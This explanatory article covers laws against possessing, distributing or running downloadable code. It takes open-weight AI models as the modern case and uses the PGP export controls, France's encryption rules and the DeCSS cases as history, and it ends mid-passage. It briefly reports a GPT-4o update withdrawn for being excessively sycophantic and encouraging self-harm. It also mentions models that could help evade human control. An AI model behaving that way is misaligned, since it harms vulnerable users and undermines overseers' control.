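# Legal bans on possessing or running downloaded code and how they were enforced

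## What does it mean to outlaw a file, or the running of it?

A legal ban on a file makes it a crime to publish, keep or use a particular piece of digital information. Governments have tried to ban encryption software, DeCSS (a program that unlocks DVDs), designs for printable guns and images of child sexual abuse. AI models are a newer candidate. The core of a modern AI model is a file, and some developers let anyone download theirs. A person with the file and a suitable computer can run the model without asking anybody, and no company can turn it off. A government that wanted to stop it would have to find the person running it or frighten them into stopping.

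### Model weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using a huge stock of examples, until the outputs become useful. The developer then saves them in a file, called the model weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in the US Commerce Department, gives a similar definition, describing weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's response to an input.

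The file is more like an enormous table than a program, and it does nothing by itself. To use it, a person needs a second piece of software, an inference engine, which loads the table into memory and does the arithmetic. With a language model, the engine splits the user's text into small units called tokens, uses the weights to score every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The same engine can run any number of lawful models, so finding it on someone's laptop proves very little without evidence of which file it loaded.

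File sizes vary widely. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file is about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a kind of compression called quantisation, reduces it to about 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) that this is still far more than a single home computer with a consumer graphics card can handle.

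Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that one top-end gaming card costing under $2,500 could run smaller models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The big open-weight models are even less far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3.

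### Downloading a model and running it

Running a small model is easy. *Use AI Models Locally*, a help page on the widely used model-sharing website Hugging Face, tells users to choose a model, choose an application from a menu on the model's page, copy the command that appears, and run it in a terminal window. For gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, a one-line command fetches the weights and starts the model. The download page for Moonshot AI's giant *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has similar instructions, with one command to install a serving program and another to start it, but owning a machine that can run the model is hard.

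Once a model is downloaded, the internet connection is optional. *llamafile*, software from a Mozilla project, runs models entirely on the user's device and works offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to fit on the phone.

A self-hosted deployment is a model running on hardware that its user controls. A person can also load the same weights onto a rented machine in a cloud provider's data centre. The two may feel identical to use, but the provider can cut off access only to the rented machine. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which gives the authorities a means of control that they lack over small ones.

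When a company keeps the weights to itself and customers send in their questions over the internet, it can monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which was getting over 3 million downloads a month. Once people have the weights, the developer has no central point from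 which to even observe what they do with the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

A developer can still attach licence terms to the download, though NTIA warns that these can be hard to enforce. A download site can delete the model's page. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, rates deletion as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still get a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Some developers also release models without using a download site. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another, so no single party controls the supply.

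### Four acts a law can prohibit

Nobody can recall the file, so a legislature has to choose which human act to punish. The four obvious candidates differ a good deal in the evidence a prosecutor would need. The examples in the table are invented, and the exact elements of each crime would depend on the statute.

| Act | Example | Evidence a prosecutor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting | An engineer sends a controlled weights file to a customer abroad without a licence. | Transfer records showing that the file crossed the border, proof that the controls cover it, and the absence of a licence |
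| Distributing | A student uploads a banned model to a file-sharing site. | The file as others received it, and account or connection records that lead back to the student |
| Possessing | A hobbyist keeps a banned model on a drive in a drawer. | The drive, a match between its contents and the banned model, and signs that the hobbyist knew what was on it |
| Running | A small firm drafts its letters with a banned model on its own server. | Traces of actual operation, such as logs, saved outputs or a witness, as well as proof of which model it was and who ran it |

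A distribution offence is the crime of publishing, supplying or exporting a file. A possession offence is knowingly having the file, whether or not it is used. A use offence is running it.

Most of the attention has gone to distribution. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter on policy options for the US government, lists prohibitions on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on online access. These measures apply to publishers and companies, and do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

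Two amendments to Britain's Sexual Offences Act 2003 differ on whether possessing a prohibited tool is a crime. *Purported intimate image generators* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating such images, but not to possess one. *Child sexual abuse image-generators* also covers possession, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. In July 2026 the official text of that section was still labelled "Prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

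Distribution is the easiest of these for prosecutors to detect, because it involves at least one other party and often an intermediary (a firm between publisher and user, such as a download site, cloud provider or payment company) that keeps records. Possession may involve nobody else, but the file stays on the drive, so whoever seizes the drive has the central piece of evidence. Running can end as soon as the owner cuts the power, and it may leave no trace if the owner has turned off the logs. So a government that cares only about running may still prefer a possession offence, because it is easier to prove. But a possession offence also catches people who keep the file for harmless reasons, including researchers who study models for safety flaws, unless the legislature writes in exceptions for them.

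### The steps of enforcement

Whether the law bans possessing a file or running it, the authorities have to define the file, find a holder, link the file to a person, prove that the person knew, and then punish them.

Defining the file is difficult. The simplest way is to list its hash, a short code computed from a file and used to recognise copies of it. But the 5.6-terabyte and 1.4-terabyte versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro have different hashes, even though they are for all practical purposes the same model. Users also retrain models and merge them with others, and recognising the resulting derivatives is a separate technical problem. A statute can instead define the file by its purpose, as the British section on child abuse image generators does with the phrase "made or adapted for use". That approach suits a tool with one criminal function, but not a general-purpose model whose owner mostly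 uses it to write emails.

Enforcers must then find the holder. A download site may have logs, but a copy passed along on a portable drive leaves none. Some owners reveal themselves by leaving their computers open to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, by the security research team SentinelLABS, describes a search it carried out with the firm Censys for computers that run Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting, and that anyone on the internet can reach. The search found 175,000, nearly a third of them in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. It covered only one program and would have missed any computer that accepts no outside connections.

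Tracing downloaded code to a machine does not establish who possessed or ran it. An internet address identifies a connection, which a family, an office or a university department may share, and several people may have the password to the same server. Investigators usually need more evidence, such as the device itself, a payment or a message.

A possession offence normally requires that the accused knew of the file, and people can be genuinely unaware of which AI model they have. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often result from many stages of modification and redistribution across several countries. Someone who installs an application containing a renamed derivative model may not know where the model came from. Deliberate users can also claim ignorance, so the prosecutor has to distinguish them from people who really didn't know.

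Finally, punishing someone requires a court with jurisdiction over them. NTIA warns that the risks will persist regardless of US policy unless other countries capable of developing such models also restrict them.

A holder's chance of being punished is the product of the chances at each step, so one unlikely step makes punishment unlikely. In a made-up example, if the definition is perfect, police find one holder in twenty, they link the file to a person in 80% of those cases, and knowledge is proved in half of the linked cases, then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2%, of holders are convicted. The expected penalty is that probability times the size of the punishment, and it may or may not deter the other 98%.

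### Reduction and elimination

Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so when police seize a drive, they remove only the copy on that drive. The person who supplied the file still has a copy, and so does everyone else who downloaded it.

A ban's success has two measures: reduction, or how far the ban cuts the number of deployments, and elimination, or whether it ends all of them. Deployments that continue after a ban takes effect are called residual deployments. A ban that cuts deployments from 1,000 to 10 achieves a 99% reduction but not elimination, because 10 residual deployments remain.

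People judge most criminal laws by how much they reduce crime. Laws against burglary have not ended burglary, but people don't consider them useless. Reduction is also the right measure when each user adds to the total harm. If each deployment sends about the same amount of spam, halving the number of deployments cuts spam by about half.

It can mislead badly when a single deployment could do serious harm. NTIA's definition of the models it studied gives an idea of what that might involve: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control. Suppose there are *R* residual deployments and each has, independently, the same probability *h* of causing a disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is

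1 − (1 − *h*)^*R*

Suppose there are 175,000 deployments, using the scan's number only for scale, and a ban removes 99% of them, leaving 1,750. If *h*, the chance that any one deployment causes disaster, is one in a thousand, disaster was practically certain before the ban and still has a probability of about 83% after it, a small gain in safety for such a large reduction. If *h* is one in a million, the same ban lowers the probability from about 16% to about 0.2%, which is well worth doing. A ban that falls short of elimination can therefore be worthwhile even when the stakes are high, but this depends on *h*, which nobody knows precisely.

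Elimination is also a very demanding standard. If enforcement has a 99.999% chance of shutting down each of the 175,000 deployments, again independently, the expected number of survivors is 1.75, and the chance of none is only about 17%. Any deployment that survives can be a source of new copies.

Assuming that every deployment is equally dangerous probably also makes the ban look more effective than it would be. People who obey a new law tend to be those who were already doing nothing alarming. If the users who give up their models are mostly the cautious ones, *h* is higher among the 1,750 remaining deployments than among the original 175,000, and the risk falls by a smaller proportion than the number of deployments.

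## What happened when governments restricted encryption software?

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, in practice a long secret number, can read it. US intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages and did not want strong encryption to spread, but some of the software was free and anyone with a modem could copy it. The US controls applied to export, so they are better evidence about distribution offences than about bans on use. France also restricted use.

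### How PGP spread abroad

In June 1991, the American software engineer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting email. It gives each user two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that user, who decrypts it with the secret key. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other privately without first finding a safe way to share a key.

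Zimmermann was in a hurry because a Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in a way for the government to read messages. He wanted the public to have good encryption before it became illegal to use, as he explained in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit.

Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalled releasing PGP by sending it to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists. The other put it on bulletin boards around the country and on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, with the label "US only". The label was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann had thought it controlled where Usenet sent the file. Volunteers around the world were soon adapting the program to other computers, and version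 2.0 came out in September 1992 in about ten foreign languages.

The Arms Export Control Act let the president list "defense articles" that nobody could export without a licence. This Munitions List included tanks, radar systems and body armour, as well as software capable of keeping information secret, such as PGP.

US law never made it a crime for an American to possess the email encryption program PGP or run it within the country, but taking it abroad could be illegal, even on an ordinary business trip. Zimmermann (1993), in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, gave Congress the example of a Boeing executive who potentially commits a federal crime by taking a laptop with PGP on it to the Paris air show.

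### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

The US Customs Service became interested soon after version 2.0 appeared, and by 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation. In November 1994 customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport, near Washington, on his way home from a speaking tour. They questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one. Press reports said a conviction would have meant 51 months in prison.

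The prosecutors had a difficult case. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet, according to *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (IEEE Cipher, 1996). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, pointed out in *Dubois' correspondence* that no law yet settled whether posting something online was an export. Zimmermann also couldn't reveal his intent during the investigation. He later wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, but that saying so then would have helped the prosecutor.

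On January 11, 1996, the prosecutor William Keane announced that the government was dropping its investigation of Zimmermann. It brought no charges and gave no reasons. Keane cautioned people against concluding that the internet was "now free for export", according to *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996), a mailing list post. Dubois likewise warned supporters that exporting encryption was still illegal, in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*.

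The case may well have failed because the legal status of posting software online was unclear, though this is a guess. The government removed the doubt ten months later. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), President Clinton directed that making encryption software available for download from abroad would count as exporting it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.

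### The book and the disk

In February 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn tested the rules by asking the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, needed an export licence. The book contains printed source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write software, for several strong encryption methods. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and the department ruled that the disk was a defense article.

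The two answers differed because of an exemption for published information. The arms rules did not apply to "technical data", roughly know-how, once it was in the public domain. The State Department (1995), rejecting Karn's appeal, reasoned that the disk could not qualify because encryption software was a working product, not technical data. A user could easily compile the text files on the disk, which means automatically converting them into a program a computer can run. Printed code had to be scanned or typed in first, and the department treated it as information.

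Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive put on the Munitions List. Richey was willing to assume that the First Amendment covered source code, but found that the government was controlling the disk because of what it could do, regardless of any ideas it might express. Karn (2000) described the policy in the headline of *The Applied Cryptography Case* as "Only Americans Can Type!" Richey, however, thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since using the code in the book took more time and effort.

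In March 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of the encryption program PGP as a $55 book, in a font that scanners could read. Zimmermann (1995) wrote in *Author's preface to the book* that the plan relied on the government finding it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt but, according to Zimmermann's declaration, never got an answer. Booksellers sold it without waiting for one. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, a message about rebuilding PGP by scanning the book, the University of Bremen mathematician Hortmann (1995) noted that international distributors seemed to ignore the foreword's warning that the book might not be exportable.

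That first book's legal position was therefore uncertain, but the next book's was clearer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration exempted printed source code from export controls in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule that took effect on December 30. The same code on a disk or CD-ROM remained under control, and the bureau reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

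Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., which Zimmermann had founded, cited this exemption when it published the source code of PGP 5.0 as printed books in June 1997. Activists bought the 12 volumes, which totaled 6,000 pages, and took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. By mid-August the code was on a University of Oslo website. Later books showed tabs and spaces as visible marks, which made scanning errors much easier to correct.

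The volunteers could already get the code without the books. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) mentions that a Dutch site had it, though nobody there had asserted that the export was legal. The books provided a legally exported copy. The effort that Richey had relied on was also needed only once, because after one team had scanned and corrected the pages, everyone else could download the result.

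### The rule changes of 1996 and 2000

The 1996 changes moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Clinton gave three reasons: people increasingly used encryption for legitimate privacy, the market for it mattered to the US economy, and Commerce could run the controls without compromising national security.

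This relaxed the controls less than it sounds. The government still required a licence for most strong encryption and continued to treat source code as a product. In the executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products were available, and excluded encryption from the usual procedures for lifting controls on that ground.

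Whether a company could export an encryption product depended largely on the length of its key. An *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Under the 1996 rule, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. For two years, companies could also export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to key recovery, a system that would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge.

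Neither 40-bit nor 56-bit keys were much of an obstacle to a determined government. In his 1993 testimony, Zimmermann described a design by Michael Wiener, of Bell Northern Research in Ottawa, for a $1 million machine that would try every 56-bit key in seven hours. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so a machine working at the same rate would try every 40-bit key in about 0.4 seconds.

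In September 1999, the US administration announced that it would substantially loosen its export controls on encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the change into effect on January 14. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses, generally after a technical review. They still needed a licence to sell to foreign governments unless the product was a retail one, and the restrictions on seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place.

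The bureau dropped even the review for source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty. A programmer only had to email the bureau the code or its web address by the time of posting. Putting the code on a public website would not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination. Karn was now effectively free to export his disk, and he let the court dismiss his case as moot.

### Why the government gave way

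Officials were slightly evasive about whether they had relaxed export controls. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", but when asked later whether it relaxed restrictions, she said no. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, also denied that it did, and said corporate pressure was not behind it. He said the old system was so complicated that it caused mistakes, and that his department had written the first draft of the new strategy.

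The officials repeatedly mentioned commerce. Steinberg wanted American companies to be able to compete with foreign ones, and Commerce Secretary William Daley said the changes would basically open the whole commercial sector to strong US encryption products. Reno conceded that wider availability would lead more terrorists and criminals to use encryption.

CIOL, a technology news site, thought instead that Clinton and Vice President Gore were trying to get ahead of events that would have ended the rules anyway. It pointed to a court defeat in May, several bills in Congress, and industry lobbying that was becoming awkward for the Democrats before the 2000 election.

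Litigation explains at most part of the change. The government beat Karn in 1996, and although it lost the Bernstein case before an appeals panel in May 1999, it could still appeal. The Bernstein case was about publishing source code, and the exemption for public source code looks like a response to it. But the case doesn't explain why the government also lifted restrictions on finished products sold by big software companies.

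Commercial pressure fits that part much better, although the administration could have resisted it. McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, noted that opponents in the Senate could easily have blocked a House bill and that Clinton had threatened a veto. Technology executives also cared more about internet taxes and liability for the Year 2000 bug than about encryption. McCullagh suggested that the security agencies may have got something in return, and pointed to a proposal to let prosecutors use decrypted evidence in court without revealing how they had decrypted it. The administration was also asking Congress to fund an FBI technical centre to help police deal with encryption. Hamre expected his own department to need a good deal of research and new tools.

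Encryption software had been available abroad for years before the retreat, so foreign availability alone cannot explain the timing. Zimmermann had told Congress in 1993 that people everywhere were writing good encryption software and that the controls no longer contained it. The government officially rejected that argument in 1996. It probably changed its position because losing customers to foreign suppliers became more costly as online business grew. The 2000 rule included a promise to keep American exporters from being at a disadvantage if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. Of the three explanations, commercial pressure has the best support, and foreign availability was one reason that pressure was so strong.

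### What the controls achieved

The export controls failed to contain PGP. By 2001, a decade after its release, Zimmermann counted a dozen companies developing products that used the same standard. The investigation may even have made PGP more popular. Zimmermann thought it did, because of the press attention and the software's "forbidden" flavour. He was in a good position to see this, but he was not a neutral witness, and there is no way to know how popular PGP would have been without the investigation.

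The controls had a much greater effect on commercial software, because an established company selling products abroad could not ignore them as an anonymous person on Usenet could. They forced companies such as Microsoft and IBM to weaken the security of web browsers, email programs and other products, according to Widescreen Review, a trade publication. *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that international communications were still vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers had to follow the rules.

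The US export controls probably mattered more than the number of PGP downloads would suggest. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, so many foreign users had weak encryption while the controls lasted, even though strong encryption was free. If the aim was to keep a large share of the world's messages readable, the policy may have worked for several years. Richey made a similar point in *Karn* when he reasoned that, whatever encryption was already available abroad, there would be more of it without the controls. The public record doesn't show how much intelligence the US gained. The controls also left ordinary people and businesses abroad with weaker protection against both criminals and spies.

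The restrictions also deterred programmers to some extent. In his 1994 preface, Zimmermann thanked volunteers from several countries but left out Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP 2.0. Zimmermann later explained that Finney lived in the US, where prosecutors could easily reach him. In this case, the threat of prosecution kept Finney's name out of the preface but didn't stop him from doing the work.

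### France's restrictions on use

The French rules more closely resemble a ban on running a program. A law of December 1990 covered the supply, export and use of encryption. Anyone using it only to prove who had sent a message, or that nobody had altered it, had to file a declaration first. Using it to keep a message's contents secret required prior authorisation from the prime minister. Someone in Paris who encrypted private letters with PGP without authorisation was breaking the law, even if they never gave the program to anyone else.

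France loosened its restrictions on encryption in stages. A 1996 law let people use encryption without authorisation if they deposited their keys with an approved third party, which could hand them to the authorities. In 1998 the government lifted restrictions on the use of 40-bit encryption. In January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that it would raise the limit to 128 bits, the key length PGP then used to encrypt the text of messages. Decrees followed in March, and a 2004 law removed all remaining restrictions on the use of encryption.

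Jospin's reasons were that online trade needed secure payments and that people and companies needed protection from electronic spying. He also argued that the existing law severely restricted legitimate encryption without giving the authorities an effective way to fight criminals who used it. The government planned instead to require people to hand over decrypted text when a court demanded it, so enforcement would target suspects rather than software.

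No prosecution of a private person merely for running PGP at home became well known, but this is weak evidence of how strictly France enforced the law, because minor cases can go unreported. The ban's effect on use is also unknown, because there is no good count of French PGP users before and after the law changed. Businesses that needed official approval had much more reason to comply than private users, whom nobody was likely to check.

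The French police could at least identify PGP users whose email they intercepted, because a message encrypted with PGP normally carries a line of plain text identifying it as a PGP message. Intercepting email would not reveal someone who encrypted only the files on their own computer.

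## Did court orders remove the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS from circulation?

Court orders removed DeCSS from particular websites, but anyone who wanted the program could still get it. The film studios were in a better legal position than the officials who had tried to contain PGP, because the studios had a statute that covered publication within the US as well as export. Their lawyers also sent the first demands within a month of the program's release.

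### How DeCSS unlocked a DVD

The studios began selling films on DVD in early 1997. People can copy a digital file over and over without losing quality, so the studios encrypted the films with CSS (Content Scramble System). Only licensed players could decrypt a disc, and the licence barred manufacturers from building players that made copies.

The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) describes the layers of keys used in CSS. A title key encrypted the film, and a disk key encrypted the title key. The disc also carried many copies of the disk key, each encrypted with one of about 400 player keys. A licensed player held at least one player key, which let it recover the disk key, then the title key, then the film.

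The system therefore depended on every manufacturer hiding its player key. Xing left the key in its software player almost unprotected, and a programmer known as "the nomad" took the software apart and worked out how CSS decrypted a film. Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, combined the nomad's code with another programmer's code for getting past the DVD drive's check for a licensed player. He added a simple interface and put the result, DeCSS, on his website on October 6, 1999.

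DeCSS saved a decrypted copy of the film on the user's hard drive. An expert for the studios took 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt *Sleepless in Seattle*, according to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Another free program could then shrink the file from over 4 gigabytes to about 650 megabytes, small enough to fit on a blank CD costing a dollar.

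Johansen uploaded the source code by mistake and withdrew it the same day. Brian Demsky, a programmer, had already downloaded it, and three days later he sent Johansen about 400 player keys. Until then, the licensing body could have stopped DeCSS from working on new discs by withdrawing Xing's key. It could hardly withdraw all 400, because that would have disabled every licensed player too. Withdrawing keys soon became irrelevant anyway, when another programmer, Frank Stevenson, produced a program that broke the encryption in under a second without any player keys.

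CSS was weak partly because of US export controls. The Norwegian appeal judges Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues noted in *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003) that US law barred exports of encryption stronger than 40 bits when the industry designed CSS. Stevenson's analysis showed that its effective strength was only 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities.

### What section 1201 prohibits

Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for instance by decrypting a film without the copyright owner's permission. It also prohibits trafficking in circumvention tools, which includes making, importing and offering them to the public. A tool is covered if it is primarily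 designed for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention.

Merely keeping a copy of DeCSS on a drive does not violate section 1201, but a court that finds a violation can order the destruction of the violator's copy.

The ban on circumvention took effect in October 2000, two years after the ban on trafficking. So for the first year after Johansen released DeCSS, section 1201 barred Americans from publishing the program but not from running it. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users from the circumvention ban. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17*, this process cannot exempt anyone from the trafficking ban. A user may therefore be allowed to unlock a disc with a program that nobody is allowed to give them.

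Violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumvention is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Anyone else faces only a civil lawsuit, with damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention if the studio doesn't try to prove its actual losses. Somebody who unlocked 20 DVDs could in theory owe up to $50,000, but the studio would first have to find out, which would be difficult because DeCSS worked without an internet connection.

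### The ban on posting and linking

In January 2000, eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, and two other people for posting DeCSS. The other two settled. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to stop posting the program while the case went on, and Corley took it off the magazine's website. He then urged readers to post copies and kept a list of links to sites that claimed to have it. By July the list had nearly 500 entries.

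Kaplan's final ruling, in August, prohibited both posting and linking. He worried that a broad rule would make people afraid to link to anything, so he limited liability to those who know the program is on the other site, know that offering it is unlawful, and maintain the link to spread the program. He expected the linking ban to matter most for foreign sites, which the studios might not be able to sue in the US.

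Corley argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this had troubled him, but thought that accepting the argument would reward defendants for getting as many other people as possible to break the law. He reasoned that a court can stop someone from setting fire to a pasture even if part of it is already burning. This is a good reason for an order against Corley, but it does not imply that the order would remove DeCSS from circulation.

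The appeal judges upheld the order in the Second Circuit's *Universal v. Corley*, ruling that code is speech but that the government can regulate what it does. Meanwhile, the magazine's website went on naming the sites without linking to them, according to Openlaw's *DeCSS*, a page run from Harvard. Nearly four weeks after Kaplan's ruling, it had a plain-text list of more than 200 addresses that readers could paste into a browser, according to a Salon article excerpted in Linux Today's *A bug in the legal code?*

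### The trade-secret case

In December 1999, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed CSS to manufacturers, sued Andrew Bunner and many other website operators in California for revealing its trade secrets. A judge ordered them to stop disclosing DeCSS. DVD CCA had also asked the judge to prohibit them from using the program, but the order didn't expressly do so.

The best figures on early enforcement appear in the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). In November 1999, lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters to website operators and hosting companies, and about 25 of the sites came down. By the end of December, the association had counted at least 118 web pages, in 11 states and 11 countries, that displayed DeCSS or linked to it, and about 93 of them were still up.

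The lawsuit prompted people to spread the code. Protesters brought diskettes and fliers that supposedly contained it to the courthouse, and printed parts of it on the backs of T-shirts. Others ran contests for the best way to distribute it.

Bunner won on appeal in February 2004. Trade secret law protects only information that is still secret, and DVD CCA couldn't show that the information was secret when Bunner posted DeCSS because it had no evidence of when he posted it. The judges also saw no point in banning disclosure of something that anyone interested could already get. They were uneasy about letting people destroy a secret by publishing it widely, and thought that doing so probably broke other laws. They ruled only on the temporary order, not on whether Bunner was liable.

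Wide circulation therefore helped Bunner's defense but not Corley's, because the copyright statute prohibits offering a circumvention tool whether or not anyone else has it. That made the statute much better suited than trade secret law to a file that had already spread. A legislature that wanted to ban a widely copied file would presumably model its law on the copyright statute.

### The prosecution of Jon Johansen

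Johansen took DeCSS down in November 1999 when a lawyer for the studios asked him to, but he soon put it back up, and it stayed up until January 24, 2000. By then, the studios and DVD CCA had reported him to Økokrim, Norway's economic crime unit. It charged him with breaking a protection to gain unauthorised access to data. According to the digital rights group EFF (2003), prosecutors had previously used that offence only against people who got into somebody else's system. Prosecutors asked for a 90-day suspended sentence and the confiscation of his computer.

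Prosecutors charged Johansen with using DeCSS privately as well as publishing it. In January 2003 the Oslo court acquitted him on both counts. Johansen said he had run DeCSS on two films, *The Matrix* and *The Fifth Element*, both bought in shops, and prosecutors could not prove he had used it on pirated discs. The judges held that the buyer of a lawful DVD is entitled to watch the film, even with equipment the producer did not intend.

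The court reasoned that Johansen's publishing the program did not normally make him an accomplice to its unlawful uses, because the same holds for anyone who supplies a product that also has lawful uses. The prosecution had chat logs in which he called his channel's members "criminals" and looked forward to copying DVDs once burners got cheaper. The court gave the chats little weight and found that the prosecution had not proved he meant to help pirates.

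Økokrim appealed and lost again in December 2003. Skjæggestad and colleagues added that Norwegian law allowed people to copy published works for private use, and that small print on a DVD cover could not take this right away. They thought buyers should be able to make backups because discs scratch easily. They also accepted Johansen's explanation that he wanted to help develop a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that lacked one, although DeCSS itself ran on Windows. Økokrim confirmed on January 5, 2004, that it would not appeal to the Supreme Court, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004).

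The Norwegian courts found no proof that anyone had used DeCSS on illegally acquired films, whereas Kaplan thought the danger of piracy was obvious. The studios' expert had swapped films with a stranger in a chat room, and an investigator had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs. Different standards of proof help explain the disagreement, since the studios had to show only a threat of injury, while Økokrim had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Norway has since changed its law, and the European Audiovisual Observatory cautioned that the same case might now end differently.

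Johansen is the only person widely known to have faced criminal charges for running DeCSS on his own discs, though there may be less prominent cases. Prosecutors probably wouldn't have noticed him if he hadn't published the program. In the US, criminal charges required a motive of commercial advantage or financial gain, which someone who only used DeCSS to watch their own films would not normally have had.

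### Shirts, poems and prime numbers

It was also unclear what counted as the program under the orders. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Corley's case that source code, compiled code and a plain English description convey the same ideas. He concluded that an order against the code alone was either too broad or too narrow. Kaplan found this testimony convincing but didn't extend the order to descriptions because the studios hadn't asked him to.

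Touretzky collected different versions in an online *Gallery of CSS Descramblers*, which included a T-shirt and an anonymous poem whose author later came forward. Schoen (2004) described the poem as 456 haiku stanzas, and Touretzky considered it a complete and correct description of the descrambling method. A programmer could write a working decrypter from it.

Phil Carmody turned the code into a prime number, one that is divisible only by itself and 1. Any computer file is a string of bytes, which can be read as a single very large whole number. Carmody took a compressed file of DVD-decrypting source code, called its number *k*, and looked for primes that began with the same bytes. One that he found, listed in PrimePages' *illegal prime*, was

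*k* × 256² + 2083

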